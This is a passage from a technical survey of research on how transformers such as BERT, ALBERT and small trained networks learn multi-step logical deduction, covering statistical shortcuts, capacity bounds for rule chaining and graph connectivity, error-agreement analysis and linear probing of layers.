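Zhang, Backurs and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT, a variant that uses the same weights in every layer, from random weights. Both networks learned the last variable earlier than almost all the others, although a network that followed the chain should learn it last. The researchers suggest that the networks were "perhaps" counting minus signs. Their evidence is the order in which the variables were learned, so the caution is fair, but it's hard to think of another method that would solve the end of the chain before the middle. Later in training, accuracy on the last variable dropped and then recovered along with the rest. By then the networks had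 apparently replaced counting with a method that works for every variable.

A further experiment showed that counting minus signs can keep a network from learning a more general solution. The researchers trained some networks on the answers for the first five variables and the last one, and others on the first five only, then tested all of them on the full chain. The networks also trained on the last answer did worse on variables just beyond the first five, even though they had more information. Counting is also fragile when the format changes. Writing "b = −a" twice adds a minus sign without changing the value of any variable, and a second chain in the same problem also makes the count unreliable.

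Both the starting weights and the data mattered. BERT networks with ordinary pretraining on text learned the last variable no earlier than the others. The researchers traced much of the benefit to two attention patterns, one linking identical tokens and one linking neighbouring tokens. When they trained a fresh network's heads to produce these patterns on random sequences, that network also avoided the count, without having seen any text.

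Some evidence suggests that ALBERT ends up following the chain. After training on only the first six variables, it was nearly perfect on the next two, while BERT did only somewhat better than chance on the next one. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, examined attention in small versions of both networks trained on chains of four clauses. In ALBERT, each clause attended mostly to the clause before it, as a step-by-step method would require. In the later layers of BERT, all the clauses attended to one token in the first clause. ALBERT also needed at least four layers to do well on four clauses, whereas BERT could manage with two. These results are consistent with ALBERT taking one step per layer and BERT using some other method. But attention patterns show only where information could come from, and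 Redman and colleagues say that further experiments are needed to show causally that ALBERT runs a loop.

### Training graphs that favour a guess

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains transformers to decide which nodes of an undirected graph are connected by a path, and identifies the two competing methods from a network's weights. An edge between A and B acts like a pair of rules, "A gives B" and "B gives A", so the task is to chain single-premise rules that run in both directions.

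The first experiment trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible edge had an 8% probability of being present. The network got almost every new graph of this kind completely right. It got almost none right when the graphs were made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate cliques, groups in which every node is joined to every other. Adding layers and tuning the training settings didn't help.

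An exact method exists, and two layers have room for it. Let $A$ be the matrix with $A_{ij} = 1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. The entry of $A^k$ for two nodes is positive exactly when a path of at most $k$ edges joins them. For their proofs, Ye and colleagues used a simplified transformer that has attention layers only and stores each layer's output next to the earlier ones instead of adding it to them. If $h$ is what the network has stored so far, a layer computes

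$$\tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(h\,W h^{\top}\right) h,$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes, $W$ holds the weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The network starts with $A$ in its store. If $W$ is the identity matrix, the product contains $A \cdot A \cdot A = A^3$, so one layer covers paths of up to three edges. The next layer multiplies three copies of that and reaches nine. With $L$ layers the network reaches $3^L$ edges. This is rule composition that joins three stretches at a time where the $k$-hop construction joins two.

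Ye and colleagues call $3^L$ the network's *capacity*. They proved that no simplified network with non-negative weights can exceed it, because every such network fails on some graph whose longest shortest path between connected nodes has $3^L + 1$ edges. (The graph needs a little over $\tfrac{7}{3} \cdot 3^L$ nodes.) Trained networks stayed within this bound even though training allowed negative weights. Two-layer networks were over 99% accurate on nodes up to nine edges apart and unreliable beyond that. The limit was 27 edges for three-layer networks and nine for an ordinary two-layer transformer.

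The longest path in a ten-node chain has nine edges, which is within the network's capacity. The network failed on two chains because training had led it to guess from *degree*, the number of edges a node has. Ye and colleagues proved that if relabelling the nodes makes no difference to the network, each layer's weights split into two parts. One part combines information only along edges and computes powers of $A$. The other adds up information from the whole graph and treats two nodes as connected if both have a high degree. This is a good guess on many random graphs but a very bad one on two cliques, where every node has a high degree and no path joins the two groups.

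The training graphs determine whether the exact method or the guess grows stronger. Graphs with separate components penalise the guess, because it connects nodes in different components. Connected graphs with paths longer than $3^L$ reward it, because the exact method can't handle paths that long and only guessing can reduce the error. If the training set contains many such graphs, the guess dominates.

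This suggests removing out-of-reach graphs from the training data, which Ye and colleagues tried. In a one-layer simplified network trained on eight-node graphs, the exact part then made up nearly all of the weights (by sum of squares). Keeping a small share of out-of-reach graphs did no harm, and the network remained perfect on separate chains as long as the exact part accounted for more than about 90% of the weights. But when the training graphs had no paths longer than two edges, one short of capacity, the network handled the shortest chains and failed on longer ones. Training only on graphs within capacity also helped the ordinary two-layer transformer, which learned to handle two ten-node chains and did better on two cliques.

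The simplified network provides the strongest evidence here of what a network has learned, because the evidence comes from its weights as well as its answers. For the ordinary transformer, the evidence is again accuracy on other graphs. The explanation also doesn't carry over directly to SimpleLogic. The hand-set BERT can do ten rounds of forward chaining and SimpleLogic needs at most six, so by that measure all of the training problems were within capacity, yet BERT still learned to use the rule count. The experiments don't establish why. Horn rules may offer more good guesses than random graphs do, or gradient descent may have more trouble finding a method that checks several premises.

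### Shortcuts that are algorithms

Counting minus signs is always right for the last variable of a single chain, and it takes far fewer steps than following the chain. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "shortcut" for methods like this, which give the correct result for every input of a given length with far fewer layers than there are steps. Guessing from the number of rules is not a shortcut in this sense, because it is not exact.

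Liu and colleagues studied *automata*, devices that read symbols one at a time and update a state from a finite set. The parity automaton, for example, flips between "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1. Simulating an automaton directly on $T$ symbols takes $T$ sequential steps. They proved that a transformer can simulate any automaton with a number of layers proportional to $\log T$. It first combines the effects of neighbouring symbols, then the effects of neighbouring pairs, and so on, much as rule composition joins rules. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. Parity needs one layer, in which attention adds up the ones and the feed-forward block determines whether the total is odd.

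Transformers also seem able to learn these solutions. The researchers trained transformers with up to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols for 19 different automata, and for every automaton the best of 20 runs got above 99% accuracy. They don't claim that the trained networks contain the constructions from their proofs, but 16 layers can't work through 100 steps at one step per layer.

So a network that doesn't do forward chaining round by round may still be running a correct algorithm. This doesn't explain BERT's scores on SimpleLogic, because an exact low-depth algorithm should give the right answers on LP problems as well as RP problems. Liu and colleagues also found that their own networks failed when the data changed. They had trained the parity network on sequences in which each symbol was a 1 with a probability of one half, and its accuracy dropped as they moved this probability up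 or down.

They attribute this to the network having learned the algorithm incompletely. With 100 fair coin flips, the number of ones is nearly always between 35 and 65. If the network counts the ones and then determines whether the count is odd, it gets almost no training on counts outside that range. A recurrent network that updates a single state symbol by symbol doesn't need the count, and it kept perfect accuracy. A transformer trained to write out the intermediate states, with attention weighted towards recent symbols, also kept perfect accuracy.

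A partly learned algorithm can therefore behave just like a statistical shortcut. BERT's failure on LP problems might come from relying on clues such as the rule count, or from a sound procedure with a component that works only on the kinds of problem RP tends to produce. The balancing experiment is good evidence that clues are at least partly responsible, and the LP network's errors on one-round problems make the second explanation less plausible, but accuracies by depth can't rule it out.

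For parity, Liu and colleagues could say more because they had a specific hypothesis, that the network was counting the ones. If so, its errors should occur at counts that were rare in training. They sorted the test sequences by the number of ones and found the errors at those counts.

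## Errors predicted in advance from the flow of information

Tian and colleagues' hypothesis about rule chaining is as specific as the one about parity. They make a few assumptions about how information moves through a transformer and work out how long a chain of rules it can follow in one forward pass. A three-layer network should always be able to chain three rules, should chain four only if they appear in a suitable order, and should never chain five.

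The prediction about four rules is the most informative. It separates problems with the same proof depth and number of rules, so a general difficulty with long chains or a habit of counting rules would not produce the same errors.

Every rule in this task has one premise. A problem lists the rules in some order and ends with a starting point. The network has to name the statement a fixed number of steps along the chain from that point. Given "B gives C", "A gives B" and the starting point A, the answer after two steps is C. Guessing helps much less than in SimpleLogic because there are many possible answers instead of just yes and no.

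### How far information can travel

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, had already found a simple mechanism in networks with more layers than steps. The first layer copies each premise to the position of its conclusion, which then holds the whole rule. In each later layer, the last position finds the rule whose premise matches its latest result and copies the conclusion. A network with $L$ layers therefore takes $L-1$ steps. When the researchers set the weights by hand to do this, an eight-layer network took seven steps without training.

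This mechanism leaves most of the network idle. While the last position takes one step, the positions of the rules could be joining rules to each other, as in rule composition. Tian and colleagues asked how far a network could get if every position did as much as possible. They assumed the following:

- Information moves only from earlier to later positions, because of the causal mask.
- In the first layer, each premise moves to the position of its conclusion.
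- In every later layer, a position receives everything held at any earlier position that has a statement in common with it.
- A position keeps whatever it already holds.

Suppose three layers must follow the chain A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F from the starting point A. After the first layer, each rule's position holds its two statements, and the last position holds only A. In the second layer, the last position picks up B from the rule A→B, and each pair of neighbouring rules combines at the position of the one that comes later in the text. In the third layer, the last position collects everything from the positions that hold A or B.

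To reach D, three steps along, the model needs a position that holds B, C and D. The rules B→C and C→D share C, so whichever rule comes later has received the other, and such a position exists whatever order the rules are in.

To reach E, the model needs one position to hold three rules, covering B, C, D and E, after only two layers. Only C→D shares a statement with both B→C and D→E, and it can receive both only if it comes after them. The model can therefore complete four steps if the third rule of the chain comes later in the text than the second and the fourth. It can never reach F, because that would take four rules in one position, and after two layers a position holds at most its own rule and one neighbour on each side.

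Oddly, this means a network should fail on four rules written in their logical order, because C→D comes before D→E and so can't receive information from it.

The same reasoning gives bounds for any number of layers. Of two neighbouring stretches of the chain, one must come later in the text, so they can always merge. The longest stretch that is guaranteed to exist at some position therefore doubles with each layer, from one rule to two to four, and the merges form a binary tree. In the best case, the middle one of three neighbouring stretches comes last and receives both of the others. The length then triples, from one to three to nine, and the merges form a ternary tree. From the second layer on, the last position extends its own chain by a stretch that was ready after the previous layer. Its total reach is

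$$1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{L-2} = 2^{L-1}-1$$

steps in the worst order and

$$1 + 3 + \dots + 3^{L-2} = \frac{3^{L-1}-1}{2}$$

in the best. Both grow exponentially with the number of layers, as the reach of Sanford and colleagues' logarithmic-depth construction does. For two layers, both bounds are 1. For three layers they are 3 and 4, for four layers 7 and 13, and for five layers 15 and 40. The range in which the order of the rules matters therefore widens quickly.

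### What the bounds assume

Tian and colleagues also describe weights that make a transformer behave in this way. For the feed-forward blocks, they rely on a theorem that a sufficiently wide block can approximate the function they need, but they don't say how wide. Their construction gives every statement its own block of coordinates, and by their spacing condition a three-layer network for 25 tokens and 81 possible statements would need vectors of nearly 120,000 numbers. The networks they trained had vectors of at most 1,024 numbers, so these networks can't store information as the construction does, though they may still pass it along the same routes.

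The upper bound holds only for networks that obey the assumptions. Some of the restrictions are harmless. Tian and colleagues prove that the last position gets no further along the chain even if the network can also match premises with conclusions in the later layers. But a transformer not bound by the assumptions could in principle use its second layer to gather all the rules at the last position, whether or not they share a statement with it, and an enormous feed-forward block could then work out the answer in one step. By the same approximation theorem, such a block exists for any fixed, finite set of problems.

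So "never five" is a prediction about networks that work by matching statements, and a trained network could have refuted it. It isn't an impossibility result like the one by Merrill and Sabharwal.

### Trained networks at their predicted limits

Tian and colleagues trained a separate small transformer, with one attention head per layer, for each number of steps. The statements were numbers from 20 to 100. As in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the difference between conclusion and premise was within one of a multiple of five for all training rules but no test rules, so no test rule had appeared in training. The datasets contained 1.2 million problems for three steps, 6 million for four and 30 million for five. Tian and colleagues used 90% of each dataset for training and went through the training data 2,000 times.

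| Layers | Steps | Predicted to be solvable | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | always | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | never | 8.4 |
| 3 | 3 | always | 99.6 |
| 3 | 4 | in some orders | 46.1 |
| 3 | 5 | never | 25.1 |

The three-step result excludes two simpler mechanisms. A network that took one step per layer after the first would stop at two steps. A network in which each rule could join only to its successor would do better but still fail on half of the orders, because the position of B→C could receive information about D only if C→D came earlier in the text. A network can reach 99.6% only if its rules can join in either direction, as the theory assumes.

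This kind of joining needs wide vectors. With 64 and 128 numbers per vector, the three-layer network scored only 9.6% and 11.9% on three-step problems, but it reached 72.2% with 256 and 99.6% with 512. A four-layer network, which can solve the same problems at one step per layer, got close to 100% with just 128. This may be because of how vectors store statements. In Wang and colleagues' model, a vector holds several statements at once by passing each through a different matrix, and reading one back brings in noise from the others. For $n$ statements in a vector of $d$ numbers, the noise is of order $\sqrt{n/d}$. Joining rules in parallel puts more statements into each vector, so the vector has to be wider to keep the noise low.

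The falling accuracy at four and five steps is weaker evidence, because longer chains may be harder to learn. Even on three steps, the networks did poorly until the researchers moved a rescaling step from the end of each block to its beginning, so a low score could mean that a solution existed but training hadn't found it.

The order of the rules provides a better test, because the same network attempts problems with favorable and unfavorable orders. On four-step problems, accuracy was about 90% when the third rule came after the second and fourth, and about 20% otherwise. The prediction of this gap came from a mechanism that researchers had found in networks trained on shorter chains, and nothing in it could be adjusted to fit the errors on four steps.

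Tian and colleagues also traced the route the information took. On a problem that the network solved, they cut one attention link or residual connection at a time and marked each one whose removal made the answer wrong. In one four-step problem, the second, third and fourth rules were 59→67, 67→74 and 74→42. The marked links followed the predicted route when 67→74 came after the other two, but were disorganised when it didn't. They also didn't follow the expected pattern on a five-step problem that the network happened to get right. This supports the theory's account of the mechanism, but the evidence comes from individual examples, so it isn't clear how often the network uses the predicted route.

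### Do the accuracies fit together?

If the rules appear in random order, each of the second, third and fourth rules is equally likely to come last of the three. The favourable case then has a probability of one third (8 of the 24 possible orders of four rules), and the overall accuracy should be

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.2 \approx 0.43.$$

This is close to the reported 46.1%. However, Tian and colleagues don't state that every order was equally likely, and an appendix to their paper gives accuracy on the four-step problems as 35–40%. Given the 90% and 20%, an overall accuracy of 46.1% implies that 37% of the problems had a favourable order, while 35–40% implies 21–29%. One third lies between these estimates, so random order is a reasonable assumption, but the figures are too rough to confirm it.

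The agreement between 43% and 46.1% doesn't test the theory itself either, because the 90% and 20% used to calculate the 43% come from the experiment. The theory alone predicts that the network solves every favourable problem and no others, which gives an accuracy of 33%. But a network could also score 33% by solving a random third of the problems, so we need to compare the theory's predictions with the network's answers problem by problem to see whether it predicts the right errors.

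### Error agreement on four-step problems

We can make this comparison with Cohen's kappa, the $\kappa$ used by Geirhos and colleagues. It is 1 if two reasoners are right and wrong on exactly the same problems, and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Here one reasoner is the theory, which counts as right on favourable problems and wrong on all the others. The second is the trained network. If a third of the problems are favourable, both are right on 30% of all problems and both are wrong on 53%, so they agree on 83%. Their accuracies are 33% and 43%, which gives a chance agreement of

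$$0.333 \times 0.433 + 0.667 \times 0.567 \approx 0.52.$$

Hence $\kappa \approx (0.83-0.52)/(1-0.52) \approx 0.65$. The theory accounts for much but not all of the pattern of errors. Because the network solves more problems than the theory allows, $\kappa$ could be at most 0.79. The result depends little on the assumption about random order, since $\kappa$ stays between 0.57 and 0.67 across the shares of favourable problems estimated above (21% to 37%).

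The correction for chance matters most when both reasoners are usually right. Two reasoners with 95% accuracy and unrelated errors still agree on 90.5% of problems. On three-step problems, the theory is always right and the network is right 99.6% of the time, so they agree on 99.6%. Chance agreement is also 99.6%, so $\kappa$ is zero. The near-perfect raw agreement gives no information about shared errors, because the theory makes none. On five-step problems, the theory is always wrong, the two agree on 74.9%, and $\kappa$ is again zero.

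Restricting the comparison to four-step problems removes differences in length, so $\kappa$ mostly reflects the order of the rules. With equal numbers of three-, four- and five-step problems, $\kappa$ would rise to 0.72, but networks with the same accuracies that ignored the order of the rules would still get 0.52, because they and the theory both do worse on longer chains. A high $\kappa$ on problems of mixed difficulty can therefore come from agreement about which problems are hard.

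### Right answers where the theory predicts failure

The theory doesn't explain why the network solves 20% of the unfavourable four-step problems and 25.1% of the five-step ones. Tian and colleagues suggest that the network may have memorised answers to five-step problems, but this is hard to reconcile with their data split, since it had never seen any of the test rules.

A network might also guess. A problem with 25 tokens contains 12 rules, so picking one of their conclusions at random would be right 8.3% of the time if the conclusions are all different. The two-layer network scored about the same on two steps, at 8.4%. To get 20%, a network would need to eliminate some of the conclusions.

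Partial information might be enough to produce the extra successes. On an unfavourable four-step problem, the last position still collects the first three steps and some of the rules that lead up to the starting point. None of these statements can be the answer. Suppose that the 12 rules form a single chain, as in the paper's definition of the task, and that the starting point is equally likely to be any of the nine that leave room for four steps. A network that excluded everything it had collected and guessed among the other conclusions would then be right about 18% of the time. This is close to the observed 20%, so the network may not need a longer chain of reasoning. But nobody has checked whether it works by elimination, and the two-layer network apparently didn't, because elimination should have raised its score to about 11%.

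Giving the theory such guesses would make its accuracy more realistic without improving $\kappa$. If the theory also got a random 20% of the unfavourable problems right, $\kappa$ would fall to about 0.50, because its lucky guesses would rarely be on the same problems as the network's. A better test would compare the wrong answers. If the network eliminates candidates, its wrong answers should rarely be statements within three steps of the starting point.

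### Other explanations of the order effect

A network might also favour some orders for reasons that have nothing to do with joining rules. In the favourable orders, the third rule tends to be near the end of the problem, close to the starting point from which the network must answer. If the network were better at using nearby rules, and the third rule happened to be the hardest to use, it could show a similar effect. A preference for rules in logical order is less plausible here, because the logical order is one of the unfavourable ones. (Large pretrained models are sensitive to the order of premises too, but possibly for other reasons.)

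Reporting accuracy separately for all 24 orders, rather than only the two averages of 90% and 20%, would help to decide between these explanations. The theory predicts high accuracy on eight orders and low accuracy on the other sixteen. Within each group, accuracy should not depend on where the first rule appears or whether the second comes before the fourth. If the model instead prefers nearby rules, accuracy should change gradually as the third rule moves towards the end.

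Another good test would be a four-layer network, for which order should start to matter at eight steps and stop mattering after thirteen. Tian and colleagues trained a four-layer network, but only on three steps, well within its predicted limit. Their evidence for the order effect comes from three-layer networks with one attention head per layer, and larger networks have more ways to move information.

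It is also unclear how to extend the theory to the Horn rules in SimpleLogic, which can have several premises. In a simple chain, a position that holds A can safely receive everything from the rule "A gives B", because A is enough to prove B. With the rule "A and B give C", if a position received C just because it held A, the network would treat C as proved without having checked B. An exact network would have to wait until both premises had arrived, possibly by routes of different lengths, and the bounds of $2^{L-1}-1$ and $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ steps don't account for this wait.

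## What probes read from the layers of a trained model

To apply a rule only when all its premises hold, a network needs some record of which statements it has proved so far. The network's errors are only indirect evidence of such a record, so researchers use probes to look for it in each layer.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

To train a probe, researchers freeze the model, run it on many problems and save the vector $h$ at a chosen position after a chosen layer. A logic solver supplies the label, for example whether D is provable in that problem. A linear probe, in the form that *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) gives, computes

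$$P(\text{label} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The probe's score is its accuracy on fresh problems. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), for instance, trains a separate probe for each layer on 80% of the data and tests it on the other 20%.

In the A-to-G example, the forward-chaining construction proves D in layer 3, so probes for D should become accurate there.

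High probe accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, and it may not even show that the model computed it. If the vectors preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A probe with several layers could in principle do the forward chaining itself. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, but they can also learn things that have little to do with the model's computation.

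Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with probes that predict a word's part of speech. In their *control task*, every distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On vectors from ELMo, a recurrent language model, two probes looked equally good until the researchers ran the control:

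| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Comparisons between layers can mislead in the same way. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). It may have been more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify from that layer.

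The control task has its own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on a control task, although another test had suggested it was selective. The paper questions whether accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe, since the model's vectors may make some random labellings easier to learn than others.

For deduction, a control that shuffles the labels between problems is more suitable than one that tests for memorised letters, because D can be provable in one problem and unprovable in the next. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this kind of shuffling for several small algorithmic tasks. For parity, the control probes stayed at about 50%, while the real ones reached at least 99.97%. But this control doesn't rule out probes that rely on features correlated with provability. If problems with many rules usually have provable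 queries, a probe that reads off the number of rules will score higher than the control probes without detecting any deduction.

### An early search for proofs in attention

In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for proofs in attention weights. They recorded how strongly the end of the input attended to each statement in each layer. A simple classifier then used these weights to predict which statements the proof used and the level of each one in the proof. They scored the classifier on a scale where 0 meant no better than the same classifier on an untrained model and 100 meant perfect.

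Researchers tested LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on deduction problems in simple English. When a problem had four statements, a classifier applied to the model's layers scored 45 for finding the useful ones and 93 for placing them in the proof. With 24 statements, the scores fell to 9 and 80, although the model still answered 86% of the problems correctly.

Hou and colleagues took their results as support for step-by-step reasoning inside the model. But they kept only proofs of depth 0 or 1, and forward chaining, backward chaining and rule composition are hard to tell apart when there is only one rule to apply. They also tested whether the attention patterns mattered for the answer in only one case, GPT-2 finding the $k$-th smallest number in a list.

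### Getting a network that deduces in one pass

Vompa and Tammet probed networks on deeper proofs. They trained the networks on problems from RP, the generator that draws rules at random, and tested them on problems from LP, the generator that chooses the answers first. Zhang and colleagues' BERT had failed this test, and the new networks did no better at first. On problems with up to 30 statements and depths of up to 6, a plain eight-layer network scored 87.9% on RP and 56.8% on LP.

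The researchers then changed three things. First, they paired each training problem with a nearly identical one that had the opposite answer. In the A-to-G example, replacing "D and A give E" with "F and A give E" makes E unprovable without changing the number of facts, rules or premises. In the RP data, this reduced the answer's correlation with the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02, and its correlation with the number of rules that conclude the query from 0.49 to 0.13, so some clues remained. The researchers acknowledge that a network might also learn to recognise the altered problems and use the old clues on the rest.

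Second, they lifted the causal mask over the problem statement.

Third, they trained each network both to answer directly and to write out a chain of thought. A training sequence contained the problem, the direct answer and the forward-chaining steps. A mask hid the answer and the steps from each other, so the network had to answer without seeing the steps, but it used the same vectors for the problem in both tasks.

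Joint training helped most, adding 18.9 percentage points to direct accuracy on LP at depths up to 6, averaged over the combinations of components that the researchers tried. Lifting the mask added 8.4 points. The paired problems added 7.1 points with joint training. Without it, they made almost no difference on LP (−0.6) and lowered accuracy on RP by 27.5 points. The researchers suggest that a network that depends entirely on clues has nothing left to learn from once the clues are gone. With all three changes, the eight-layer network scored 98.4% on RP and 85.7% on LP.

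These networks are useful for finding out what a transformer can learn, but less useful for finding out what it learns from answers alone. The written steps in their training data are forward chaining, so any similar pattern in their activations may come from that data.

### More layers, and a gap that remains

Vompa and Tammet next increased the number of layers, keeping all three changes. The table gives the percent accuracy on LP problems with up to 30 statements.

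| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | Chain of thought, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | Chain of thought, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

A model needs 48 layers on LP and 16 on RP for the accuracy of its direct answers to come within 1% of chain of thought at each training depth. The 128-layer network also scored 100.0% on LP\*, the variant on which BERT had failed even after training on both RP and LP. On this evidence, its answers up to depth 6 are practically the same as those of an exact algorithm.

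Beyond depth 6, the gap remains on LP and LP\*. It closes in one test, on RP problems with up to 60 statements, but chain of thought reached only 81.0% there with 128 layers. The remaining errors are evidence against plain forward chaining. At one round per layer, 128 layers are more than enough for twelve rounds, yet the network got 6.8% of the deeper LP problems wrong.

Adding attention heads or training for longer helped much less. Going from four heads per layer to 16 raised the eight-layer network's accuracy on LP to 90.6%, and training four times as long raised it to 87.2%. Extra layers didn't help without joint training. A 32-layer network trained only on direct answers scored 61.6%.

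None of the networks in the table has feed-forward blocks, so they can't be running Zhang and colleagues' construction unmodified, because it uses those blocks to check that all premises hold. In the construction, a hand-set BERT, all the layers that do the chaining have identical weights, and results from networks with feed-forward blocks hint that this design suits the task. Vompa and Tammet trained a network that applies a single layer eight times. With feed-forward blocks, it scored 95.9% on LP, compared with 89.1% for eight separate layers. Without the blocks, repeating a layer made hardly any difference.

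### Undoing the rotations between layers

A probe trained on one layer often fails on the next, because each layer changes how the vectors represent the same information. Vompa and Tammet assume that much of this change is a rotation, and they undo it before reading anything off. They collect the vectors for a sample of training problems in a matrix $H_\ell$ for layer $\ell$ and $H_L$ for the last layer, and find

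$$R_\ell = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert H_\ell R - H_L \rVert_F,$$

the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings the earlier vectors as close as possible to the final ones. For a new problem, they rotate the vector at some position and rescale it as the network does before its output. They then compare the result $\hat h$ with $w_p$ and $w_u$, the vectors that the network itself uses to choose between "provable" and "unprovable":

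$$P(\text{provable}) = \frac{e^{\hat h \cdot w_p}}{e^{\hat h \cdot w_p} + e^{\hat h \cdot w_u}}.$$

The probe doesn't use a classifier trained on labels, so it can't memorise them. Rotations also preserve distances and angles, so the probe can't separate provable from unprovable cases unless they are already separate in the layer.

The method can still pick up clues, because it fits the rotation to the final vectors, which already contain the network's answer. If an early layer records the number of rules, which correlates with the answer, the rotation may turn it towards the direction that stands for "provable". An early reading could then be a good guess based on the number of rules rather than a finished deduction.

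### When the answer becomes readable

Vompa and Tammet applied the probe to the query's position in an eight-layer network with all three changes. When every rule had one premise, the probe's reading settled on the correct answer by about layer $\lceil \log_2 \delta \rceil$ for three quarters of the problems, where $\delta$ is the depth. When every rule had three premises, it took until about layer $\delta$. At depth 6, these are layers 3 and 6.

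Rule composition predicts the first pattern, and the second fits forward chaining at one round per layer. The same network seems to use composition, which is faster, when rules are simple, and forward chaining when composition would have to track too many premises.

The accuracies of networks with different numbers of layers are a second line of evidence. In this table, "1", "2" and "3" mean RP problems whose rules all have that number of premises. All figures are direct accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs.

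| Depth | Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 84 | 70 | 60 | 54 |
| 5 | 4 | 92 | 80 | 65 | 58 |
| 5 | 8 | 98 | 97 | 90 | 69 |
| 6 | 2 | 85 | 68 | 59 | 53 |
| 6 | 4 | 92 | 77 | 60 | 57 |
| 6 | 8 | 95 | 93 | 81 | 62 |

Four layers are too few for five rounds of forward chaining. The four-layer network still scored 92% at depth 5 when rules had one premise, but only 65% when they had three, roughly as expected if it composes rules. With eight layers, enough for forward chaining, the difference shrank to eight points. All problems within a column have the same rule length, so the network can't use it as a clue. Wider vectors significantly improved only the four-layer networks, which also fits composition, since composed rules with many premises take up more space.

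The two-layer networks fit this account less well. On one-premise problems they scored between 84% and 86% at every depth from 2 to 6, whereas a network that doubled its reach with each layer should be nearly perfect up to depth 4 and then drop to about 50%. They more likely relied on some clue that works on RP but not on LP than on a faster kind of composition. Faster composition could produce the flat curve, since Ye and colleagues' two-layer networks covered nine edges, but it should also have led to high scores on LP, where rules have 1.7 premises on average, and the networks scored only about 54% there.

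This weakens the one-premise result. If two layers are enough to guess 85% of the answers, the probe could read the correct answer for three quarters of the problems by layer 2 without any chaining. Guesses should be readable at the same layer for problems of every depth. The reported layer does rise with depth, which is evidence against guessing, but it rises only from 0 to 3. The three-premise result is more convincing because the two-layer networks scored only about 60% on problems of depth 5 and 6, so guessing would not meet the three-quarters criterion.

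Results from the network that repeats a single layer support the same conclusion. At depth 6, probes could read its answer before the sixth repetition on RP problems, but only at the sixth or later on LP problems. Vompa and Tammet regard the early readings on RP as signs of a shortcut.

### Two misfits

Neither algorithm explains all the results, as Vompa and Tammet concede. Forward chaining to depth 6 needs about six layers, plus perhaps one or two to read the problem and give the answer. The input needs little parsing because each token is labeled as part of a fact, premise, conclusion or query. But closing the gap on LP took 48 layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues found that for simpler chains of two to four steps, the number of layers needed grew only linearly with the number of steps, though the training data needed grew exponentially.

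Composing rules could explain the extra computation, because the number of composed rules can grow very quickly. But it isn't clear why this would need more layers rather than more attention heads.

Composition also doesn't easily explain what the probe finds at other positions. When Vompa and Tammet applied the probe to every token of LP problems, they could read which statements were provable more easily in networks with more layers. Composition doesn't require marking these statements, because joining "A gives B" and "B gives C" into "A gives C" doesn't establish whether B holds. Forward chaining, unlike backward chaining, marks every provable statement whatever the query is, so this result is the best evidence for forward chaining in the larger networks.

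Vompa and Tammet suggest that the network may not have learned a single algorithm, and that what it does may fall between the two. Joint training allows another explanation. To write the next step, the network has to find a statement that is now provable, using the same vectors it uses for the direct answer. The marks on intermediate statements may serve the written steps, while the direct answer depends on something else. A probe can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't change anything in the network.

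### Errors in written steps and in direct answers

Vompa and Tammet call an error a *hallucinated deduction* when the model derives a fact that the premises don't support, and a *missed deduction* when it fails to derive a provable one. Before they added the paired problems, most errors were hallucinated deductions, which seems to contradict the prediction of one-sided errors. With the paired problems, the two kinds were about equally frequent.

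However, these errors come from chains of thought written by networks trained on RP and tested on LP. Each step requires applying only one rule, so a shortage of layers is an unlikely cause. A hallucinated step suggests that the network applied a rule with an unproved premise, which the construction's threshold is meant to prevent. The counts are therefore evidence that the networks do not apply rules exactly when they write out their steps, but they do not test the prediction about direct answers.

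The direct accuracies provide a crude test of whether a network errs in only one direction. If half of the queries are provable, such a network must score at least 50%, because it gets one half entirely right. On LP problems with up to 60 statements and depths from 7 to 12, the plain eight-layer network scored 45.2%, and the network with joint training and the lifted mask, but without the paired problems, scored 47.8%. If these test sets were balanced like the training data, both networks called some provable statements unprovable and some unprovable ones provable, so neither was simply a forward chainer that stopped too early, which would make only the first kind of error.

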